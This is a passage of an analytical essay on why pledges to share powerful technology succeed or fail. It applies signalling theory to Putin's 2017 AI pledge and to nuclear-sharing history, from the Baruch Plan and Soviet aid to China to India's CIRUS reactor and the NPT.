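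*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports laboratory tests of Kydd's model in which signals had effects in the directions he predicted. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports survey experiments in which Americans responded to signals about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. In these experiments, however, the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. An early transfer of AI might likewise win over officials in B who already favoured cooperation and leave the most suspicious ones unmoved. The 81% in the calculation depends on the assumption that everyone in B's government weighs the evidence in the same way.

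### Seven tests for a pledge

These arguments suggest seven tests that a rival can apply to any offer to share technology. Putin's 2017 pledge does badly on most of them.

| Test | Why it matters | Putin's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Does delivery start now? | The pledger still wants the rival's restraint, so it still has a reason to deliver | No. Russia would share only after it became a leader |
| Is bluffing costly? | If it is free, insincere states will make the same pledge | No. It cost Putin a sentence |
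| Does the pledge name the item, recipient and date? | Otherwise the pledger can decide later what it meant | It names only "the entire world" |
| Can the rival check what it receives? | A state loses little by breaking a promise if nobody can tell | No. Putin offered no way to find out what Russia had kept back |
| Is the gift irrevocable? | A supplier can use a gift that it can withdraw as a threat | Unclear. Russia could not take back know-how, but it could stop supplying products |
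| Does the pledger have the domestic power to deliver? | Companies, a parliament or the next government may block the transfer | Mostly yes, while Putin stayed in office |
| Does it meet the rival's actual fear? | A welcome gift may leave the reason for racing untouched | Partly. Putin objected to monopoly but said nothing about military AI |

An example from Schelling shows why vague pledges are hard to check. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan of aid to post-war Europe said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had raised or cut any country's aid. Putin's pledge similarly did not define what would count as leading in AI, so a later Russian government could always claim that Russia was not yet leading.

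Schelling proposed overcoming distrust by dividing a bargain into small parts. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one payment. States could exchange AI research in the same way, releasing one method at a time. Neither side could take back a method it had released, but either could stop if the other did. The arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want the next instalment, and a state that has won the race may no longer want it.

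Russia does best on domestic power, but that same power can make its promises harder to believe. Schelling observed that American negotiators can hold a position more firmly when Congress has fixed it by law, because foreign governments can see that the negotiators are not free to give way. Putin could have ordered Russian state companies to share their technology, but he could have cancelled the order just as easily.

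Myerson argues that the strongest countries find it hardest to convince others that they will show restraint. A state that led in military AI would have to persuade its rivals that it would not use its lead against them, and giving them civilian software would be little evidence of that.

Russia could have started sharing before it led the field. The government could have published the code of a working system on the day of the open lesson and set a date for the next release, which would have met several of the tests. But Russia was so far behind that it had little the United States or China lacked, so even prompt delivery would have been a weak signal to them.

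### The case for moving first

A state that waits for a treaty may wait for years. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without one, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small conciliatory step, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival responds. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to defend itself. The state can take a larger step next if the rival responds, but if the rival takes advantage, the state answers in kind and later tries again.

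*Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on strategies of this kind, quotes the argument that the arms race itself grew out of unilateral steps, with each side building more missiles in response to the other even though no treaty required it. Supporters of GRIT hoped that the two sides could reduce their arms in the same way, each responding to the other's cuts.

Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argues in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that two American presidents used the approach. On 10 June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other gestures followed, including Kennedy's offer of a joint expedition to the Moon, but by the autumn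 the improvement in relations had begun to stall.

Her second case is George H. W. Bush. On 27 September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, he announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. This is the stronger of the two cases because both governments gave up deployed weapons and the Soviet announcement followed so quickly.

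Neither case shows that Osgood's theory caused the result. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book, including a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The idea therefore probably reached Kennedy's office, but this is not evidence that he acted on it. Osgood did not join an advisory board of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until 1964.

Both episodes had other causes. In 1963 the Cuban missile crisis was less than a year old, and negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes the campaign against atmospheric tests largely to public alarm about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that had turned up in milk. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, had already called for ending hydrogen-bomb tests in 1956. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup, and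 both governments had reason to fear losing control of small, scattered nuclear weapons. They might have withdrawn many of these weapons even without a theory of reciprocity.

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers continued them. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects that GRIT does not ensure that a state which proved trustworthy on small matters will stay trustworthy when the stakes rise, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round.

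The larger difficulty for a sharing pledge is that Kennedy and Bush offered the Soviet Union restraint, not technology. Kennedy could have resumed testing if the Soviet Union had done so, but a state cannot take back training methods it has published. Restraint also reduces the threat directly without making the rival stronger, whereas shared know-how may help a lagging state enter the race. The 1963 and 1991 cases suggest starting with a small step that the other side can see, but they are not evidence that giving a rival technology makes it slow down.

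### Other reasons to make a pledge

A government can gain from a pledge even if no rival slows down. It may want prestige, since a promise to share with the whole world makes a country look generous and important. It may also want markets, because engineers who train on its systems are likely to keep buying them. Neither motive makes the pledge insincere, and a commercial motive makes delivery more believable because the seller profits from it. However, the goods will go to paying customers and perhaps never to the main rival.

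A government can also use a pledge to shift blame. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference to settle the crisis. Fearon explains this as an effort to avoid looking like the aggressor, which might have cost him support at home and turned British opinion against Germany. A government offering to share technology can do the same by attaching terms that its rival is sure to reject, such as inspection of every laboratory, and then citing the refusal as proof of bad intentions. But a sincere government might ask for the same inspections because it fears that the rival will misuse the technology, so observers cannot tell from the refusal alone why the government made the offer.

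Putin's pledge could have served any of these purposes. It made Russia sound generous about a lead it did not have, advertised its nuclear exports, and implied that whichever country did lead in AI ought to share. A foreign government could have tested how serious he was by asking for a first delivery. Russia would then have had to hand something over or explain why not, and either response would have been better evidence of his intentions than the speech.

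## Why did the offers to share atomic energy fail in 1945–1949?

Unlike Russia with AI in 2017, the United States had a lead worth sharing in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Between 1944 and 1946, its scientists and officials drew up plans to share atomic energy with the Soviet Union or hand it to an international body. None came into force. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and the arms race the planners had feared followed.

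### Bohr's case for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, their wartime bomb programme, and to begin negotiations before the bomb was finished. He proposed this to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944 and to President Franklin Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says he asked for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. Bohr did not say in what order this should happen or who would check it. Open contact among scientists would presumably have provided some of the checking, since a large weapons programme is hard to hide from physicists who visit each other's laboratories.

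Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and Roosevelt wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. In September they agreed between themselves on post-war atomic cooperation. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had not consulted the Americans who had studied the subject. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement he and Churchill had initialled, and had to ask Britain for one.

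Bush and the chemist James Conant suggested a narrower kind of sharing the same month. The United States would give all countries the science, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and accept inspection by an international organisation. They thought other countries could catch up within four years, so the secret would soon lose its value.

### Stimson's direct approach

In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, doubted that it would be safe to share atomic energy before the Soviet Union guaranteed individual liberties in practice. By 11 September he had decided that demanding this guarantee would only cause resentment. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he proposed that the United States consult Britain and then go straight to Moscow. All three governments would stop improving and making bombs. The United States would impound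 the ones it had, and no one would use a bomb unless all three agreed. They might also exchange the benefits of later work on commercial and humanitarian uses. France, China and the United Nations would join afterwards.

Stimson's proposal consisted mostly of restraint. It offered to share only future civilian benefits and named no inspectors. He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviet Union get a bomb slightly sooner. But he saw a greater danger in negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", which he thought would spur the Soviet Union to greater efforts and make a later agreement less likely. He cared less about whether it took four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner by then.

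The cabinet discussed the question on 21 September. Stimson's successor, Patterson, agreed with him completely in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but some at the meeting thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. In polls that month, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought their country could not keep it for long.

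### The three-power declaration

In November Bush drew up a more cautious plan, to be negotiated through the United Nations, the route Stimson had warned against. In the first of its three stages, scientists from every country would gain free access to basic research. In the second, inspectors would start work while governments gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how, for commercial use only. In the third, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

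James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, liked the idea because it spared him from dealing directly with the Soviets, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. But he wanted to know what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, suggested voluntarily making the bomb material unusable without a period of preparation, to show that the world faced no threat of sudden attack. Osgood would later recommend small unilateral steps of this kind.

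On 15 November, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a declaration that contained no such step. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that fully reciprocated, but to share industrial know-how only once there were "effective enforceable safeguards" (Truman Library, 1945), meaning inspection and other checks to show that civilian technology was not going into weapons. They wanted these safeguards because power plants and bombs depend on many of the same processes. A United Nations commission would work out the details in stages, and each stage had to succeed before the next began.

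Earlier in the declaration, the three leaders had expressed doubt that anyone could fully meet their condition. They said that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that an aggressive nation would not make atomic weapons. A Soviet official could reasonably have concluded that the three would never share their industrial know-how.

In Moscow the following month, Byrnes presented a version in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. He had also left out key passages about the stages, which angered Truman, and he later had to restore them. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

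### The Atomic Development Authority

The most detailed plan was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, published in March 1946. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, did most of the drafting.

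The consultants argued in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspection alone could not work, because inspectors could not police countries that were competing in the dangerous parts of the technology. An inspector at a national uranium plant would have to judge what the government meant to do with the output, and the government could change its mind after the visit. If no country had the right to own such a plant, the inspector would only have to find one to establish a violation.

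*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, do the dangerous work itself and that individual countries do the rest under moderate controls.

| Activity | Who would run it | How the Authority would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | It would own the ore and search for secret mines |
| Making material that could go into bombs | The Authority, which would take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | It would own the plants |
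| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | No country could do this work |
| Power reactors judged safe | Countries and companies | It would supply the fuel, license and inspect the reactors, and help to design them |
| All other research | Countries and private bodies | Light regulation |

Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Authority was to have laboratories because an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat. Its staff would need to understand new routes to the bomb before anyone else used them.

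It would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed, each major power could seize the plants on its own territory, so none would be far ahead. This resembles the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which the laggard's ability to return to the race gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Spreading the plants may also have been the most valuable part of the offer for the Soviet Union, which would presumably have gained plants built with American know-how.

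The plan relied on two technical assumptions that later proved wrong. The first was that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, so that the fuel would still produce power but could not easily explode. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with great effort, and Groves was among those who attacked the idea as soon as the report was published. The second was that high-grade uranium was rare enough for one body to control. By the 1950s it was clearly much more plentiful, and President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme did not include international ownership of the mines. An agreement made in 1946 might therefore have broken down within a few years even if both sides had kept to it.

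Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, countries would first negotiate and ratify a charter, which would probably set the order of later steps. The United States would then hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last. Oppenheimer and his colleagues accepted that sharing any American knowledge could speed up a rival's work on the bomb, which is a reason to disclose it gradually. They did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the Authority would destroy the ones it received.

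### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made their plan tougher. He presented it on 14 June 1946.

According to OSTI's *international control*, Baruch promised violators "immediate and certain" punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had not proposed automatic punishment. Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and the Authority would own or manage only what was potentially dangerous to world security.

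Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal for a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any. One committee under the Security Council would organise the exchange of atomic information and another would see that countries obeyed the treaty, but the veto would apply to both. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

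The Soviet position on inspection shifted a little that autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet physicist had warned that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested that the Soviet Union propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the idea two days later. But those bodies would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

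Baruch's final text, which Gromyko sent to Moscow in December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946), was still a long way from this. Under it, inspectors could enter and leave any country freely, and only the Authority could do research on atomic weapons. Governments would dispose of their existing bombs, but the commission would decide when each stage was over.

Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the negotiators admitted a stalemate in their third report, in May 1948, but kept meeting until November 1949.

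### The dispute over who goes first

The United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want a world without national atomic weapons. They disagreed about which of them would be vulnerable during the transition, and each proposed a sequence of steps that protected itself.

If both sides had followed Baruch's sequence and the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, along with a survey of Soviet uranium and perhaps a list of atomic sites to attack. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

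If the arrangement had followed Gromyko's sequence and collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and no inspectors to tell it whether a secret Soviet bomb programme was continuing.

Schelling's remedy for this kind of distrust is to divide the bargain into small, matching instalments, but the two sides had few comparable concessions to exchange. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs after destroying them, but the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its mines secret again after disclosing them. The United States would also have kept its knowledge of how to build bombs, while Baruch's treaty would have barred the Soviet Union from doing the research to acquire it. A smaller first exchange might have been possible, but the two governments would still have had to agree on what each concession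 was worth.

The argument over the veto mattered less than Baruch believed. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, whatever the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly compromise on it. Keeping the veto did matter to the Soviet Union, which was outnumbered in the Security Council and feared that the majority would use the Authority against it. The physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

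### What the two governments did meanwhile

The United States made its largest open release of atomic know-how in these years outside any offer to share it. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the physicist Henry Smyth's account of the Manhattan Project. Groves supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set limits on what scientists could discuss in public. He thought the report would help the Soviet Union little, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The report showed how large an effort was needed and hinted at which methods worked. Groves cut a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the change. The Smyth Report helped the Soviet programme and brought no restraint in return, although the United States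 had not asked for any.

Other actions by the United States made its offers harder to believe. While American planners were discussing international ownership of uranium, Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust the United States ran with its allies controlled 97% of world output. On 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and another under water on 25 July. Zaidi and Dafoe see the tests as partly a product of rivalry between the armed services, but to a foreign government the United States still appeared to be perfecting a weapon it was offering to give up.

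On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission. It also prohibited sharing even industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. Truman had promised them "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but by the following May they were disputing its meaning with the Americans. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) reported that Attlee was urging Canada to take a strong position. A later treaty could have overridden the Act, so it did not rule out Baruch's plan. But the Soviet Union had little reason to expect the United States to share atomic information that it withheld from its closest allies.

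The United States kept making bombs throughout the negotiations, though it had far fewer than most people assumed. A war plan of January 1946 required 196, but it had only about seven at the end of that year and 13 at the end of 1947. Truman was shocked when he learned how few there were. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a full exchange of information would have revealed this weakness to Stalin.

Soviet conduct was no more reassuring. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and spies in the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were passing American secrets to the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence even approached Bohr in 1945, and the Cold War International History Project's *Bulletin* (1994) published the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria's report to Stalin on the approach. In February 1946 American newspapers reported on Soviet atomic spies, and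 support for international control fell sharply just before the consultants finished their plan. Espionage also weakened the United States' bargaining position, because the Soviet Union was already getting some American know-how without an agreement.

### Three explanations for the failure

One explanation is that the American offer was insincere. Baruch and his advisers thought that the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades without a deal, and they preferred that to making further concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Some historians think the plan was propaganda from the start. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer later called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". This explanation fits Baruch better than it fits earlier planners.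 Stimson was prepared to risk an earlier Soviet bomb, and the evidence suggests that Lilienthal's consultants believed their plan could work.

A second explanation is that no offer could have succeeded because Stalin had already decided to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Holloway likewise argues that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not mean he wanted an agreement, since he also had political reasons to appear reasonable. But Stalin launched the crash programme only after Hiroshima, so his decision does not prove that Bohr's approach would have failed a year earlier. Gromyko also said that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If so, Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he expected the United States to keep its own.

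The third explanation is that the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other too much for any wording of an agreement to help. By 1946 they were in dispute over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States would probably have looked to Stalin like a threat to his regime, because it would have opened a closed country to foreigners and shown them what to bomb. The looser inspection he could have accepted would have left the United States open to a surprise like the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

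Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved international control. Saving it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides or a far greater fear of an arms race. Even so, they are struck that hard-headed officials supported such a radical plan for a time. Those officials dropped it quickly when relations worsened.

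Secrecy also distorted American policy. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and few people had the information to challenge him. Officials who believed him saw little reason to give up a lead that seemed likely to last. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was much closer, but secrecy rules had kept them from making their case.

The verdict is limited because it rests on a single case and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the case for lessons about technologies such as AI, but they warn that companies develop most AI and that AI is harder to monitor from outside than nuclear weapons.

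Distrust is the most convincing of the three explanations because it accounts for much of the evidence for the other two. A government that expects its rival to cheat will put its own concessions last, as the United States did in the Baruch Plan, and will keep building weapons while it talks, as both the Americans and the Soviets did. But nobody tried Stimson's alternative, a direct offer to Moscow that began with a halt to American bomb-making, so the evidence cannot show that it would have failed.

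### The seven tests

The American plans were much more serious than Putin's pledge and do better on several of the seven tests. The comparison also shows what Baruch's plan gained and lost by replacing Stimson's reliance on trust with controls.

| Test | Stimson's proposal, 1945 | Baruch's plan, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Does delivery start now? | Partly. The halt to bomb-making would begin with the agreement, and sharing would come later | Mostly no. Industrial know-how and bombs would come in later stages |
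| Is bluffing costly? | Somewhat. The United States would stop adding to its lead | Not at first. It could leave after the survey of Soviet materials |
| Does the pledge name the item, recipient and date? | It names the recipients, but the benefits are vague and there is no date | It names the items and recipients, but not when each stage would end |
| Can the rival check what it receives? | No. Stimson proposed no inspection | Largely yes, once the Authority was working |
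| Is the gift irrevocable? | No. The United States could start making bombs again | The know-how is, but the United States could rebuild its bombs |
| Does the pledger have the domestic power to deliver? | Doubtful. The cabinet was divided and the public opposed sharing the secret | Doubtful. It would have needed approval in Congress, which had just voted for secrecy |
| Does it meet the rival's actual fear? | Partly. It treated the Soviet Union as a partner | No. The American monopoly would last through most of the transition |

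Baruch's plan did worst on the last test. Stalin lacked a counterweight to the American bomb, and a promise of civilian atomic energy did not provide one. The plan would have kept him without one for an unknown number of years, while foreign inspectors surveyed his country and the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet crash programme did not require him to trust anyone, and it gave him a bomb in four years.

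## What happened when nuclear technology was shared?

Although the plans of 1945 and 1946 failed, the two superpowers and several other countries began to share nuclear technology in the 1950s. They supplied reactors, fuel, training and, in one case, much of what an ally needed to build a bomb. Russia has also exported nuclear technology, and Putin cited those exports as his model for AI.

### Atoms for Peace

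In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments with nuclear programmes give uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear explosion, to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it for use in agriculture, medicine and especially electricity generation in places short of power. The first contributions would be small. A dispute over inspection had helped to defeat the earlier Baruch Plan, and Eisenhower saw an advantage in a scheme that governments could start without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection.

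Eisenhower wanted the pool of nuclear material to slow the arms race as well as spread the benefits of nuclear technology. One of his stated aims was to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, which could happen only if governments gave material away faster than they produced it. A country that made ten tonnes a year and donated one would still add nine tonnes to its stockpile. Soviet diplomats also objected in 1954 that spreading power reactors could spread the means of making weapons, because the reactors produce plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

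The pool never amounted to much. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, became mainly an inspectorate and a source of technical help. *IAEA Technical Cooperation* (Barretto and Cetto, 2005) put the value of the agency's direct assistance up to then at more than $1.3 billion.

Most sharing took place directly between governments. In 1954 Congress loosened the secrecy law it had passed in 1946, and the United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, small reactors used for experiments and training. In August 1955 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and exchanged many papers, including formerly secret work on extracting plutonium from used fuel. Bohr, who had asked for such openness in 1944, gave one of the evening lectures.

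The Eisenhower Library, in *Atoms for Peace*, calls Eisenhower's speech his most important nuclear initiative as president, but any effect on the arms race is hard to find. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to about 18,600 in 1960, according to declassified US government figures. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 120 warheads in 1953 and 1,600 in 1960.

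Atoms for Peace was quicker to deliver than Baruch's plan, because it began supplying reactors and training within a few years and without a treaty. But it did little to address Soviet fears, because giving a research reactor to a university in a third country did not reduce the threat that American bombers posed to Soviet cities.

### Soviet help to China

The Soviet Union went much further with China. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, drew on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews. In 1954 Khrushchev agreed to help China, but only with peaceful atomic energy. He was competing for the Soviet leadership after Stalin's death and wanted the support of China's leader, Mao Zedong. Soviet specialists helped China build a research reactor, prospect for uranium and train scientists. According to Shen and Xia, the number of nuclear physicists at China's Institute of Physics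 grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years.

Mao had wanted a bomb from the start. According to the memoirs of the chief Soviet adviser in China, Chinese officials repeatedly told the Soviets that they wanted material for a bomb more than power stations, and the Soviet government declined to respond.

Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer of 1957, after senior colleagues had tried to remove him. He sent an envoy to ask Mao for support, received it, and within weeks offered help with weapons. In an agreement of 15 October, the Soviet Union promised China a complete atomic industry. It would sell China equipment for enriching uranium, supply the gas to start the plant, provide sample missiles, help to design a test site and hand over a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

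Much of the aid the Soviet Union had promised China arrived. In December 1957 two trains brought missiles and related equipment, and 103 specialists came to teach Chinese soldiers to use them. But the missile was the R-2, an improved German V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. Soviet experts could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. The Soviet Union also held back some uranium enrichment technology, including the porous barrier that separates lighter atoms from heavier ones. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons programme, concluded that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment so that they could stay well ahead.

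Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without telling the Soviet Union in advance. Khrushchev then had to extend Soviet nuclear protection to China. Later, a Sidewinder, a new American air-to-air missile, landed in China without exploding. The Chinese took months to hand it over to the Soviets for study, and the key part of its heat-seeking sensor was missing.

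As late as April 1958, Khrushchev assured the Chinese premier that the bomb model would come soon. Soviet officials then stalled by asking China to build a secure storeroom for it, and then a more secure one. By one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. On 20 June 1959, the Soviet party leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. It said that the Soviet Union and China could reconsider the question in two years. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left China, taking important blueprints with them.

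The 1957 agreement was far more specific than Putin's pledge. It named the recipient, listed the items and set dates for some of them, and Khrushchev seems to have meant it when he approved it. He broke it because his interests changed. In 1957 he needed Mao's support to strengthen his position at home, but by 1959 that position was secure and he cared more about an agreement with the West. The commitment problem thus arose even between allies, who have much more reason than rivals to keep their promises.

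The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear help too late to stop China from building a bomb. Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects it had promised were complete by September 1960, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The Chinese code-named their first bomb 596, after June 1959, the month the Soviet Union broke its promise, and tested it on 16 October 1964. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the decision to withdraw a "blunder", because it left his government without leverage over a programme it could no longer stop.

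Scholars disagree about how much Soviet aid helped China's nuclear programme. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects Soviet claims that the aid saved China at least 15 years, and argues that it became a hindrance in the long term. Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid. The evidence seems to favour their view, since China had few nuclear scientists and little industry when the aid began, but nobody can say how many years it saved.

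In return, China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. But China did not reply when the Soviet Union asked it in 1958 to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons. By 1969, twelve years after the agreement, the Soviet Union faced a nuclear-armed rival that it had helped to create. After clashes on their border, Mao was worried about a Soviet nuclear strike. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) quotes a 1969 Chinese party report urging the country to prepare for nuclear war with both superpowers.

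### The Canadian reactor in India

India received a research reactor and a supply of heavy water, both of which it promised to use for peaceful purposes. It received no help with weapons. Canada gave India the reactor through the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia, under an agreement of 28 April 1956 (summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor*, 1956). Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, and trained Indian staff. India provided the site, labour and local materials. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows the reactor's neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue.

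Any reactor fuelled with natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium. If operators take the fuel out early, the plutonium is especially suitable for weapons. India built a plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, to extract the plutonium. Canadian experts told American diplomats that India had irradiated some of the fuel lightly enough to yield weapons-grade plutonium, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. They thought India could make up to 12 kilograms a year, about twice the amount in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

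Canada and the United States had little means of checking. In *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, calls the safeguards on the reactor lax and those on the heavy water weak. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable, records a warning from Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board two years earlier. The board thought India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

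India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had spent years studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. The United States had told India in 1970 that it would not accept such an explosion as a peaceful use of the heavy water it had supplied. Indian officials disagreed, and the 1956 agreements did not settle whether such explosions counted as peaceful use. India's promise was too vague for anyone to prove that India had broken it, as with the Marshall Plan aid that Schelling described.

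Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take back the training or the reactor, which ran until 2010. India had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb two years later. Soviet help to China therefore probably added to India's reasons for wanting a bomb, while Canadian help gave it the plutonium. Pakistan, India's rival, had begun a weapons programme in 1972. The technology that Canada and the Soviet Union had shared, for different reasons, had contributed to a new arms race in Asia.

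### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 tied access to civilian technology to a promise not to build weapons. All members except the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race.

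The restraint comes from the countries that are behind, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a superpower no reward for building fewer warheads.

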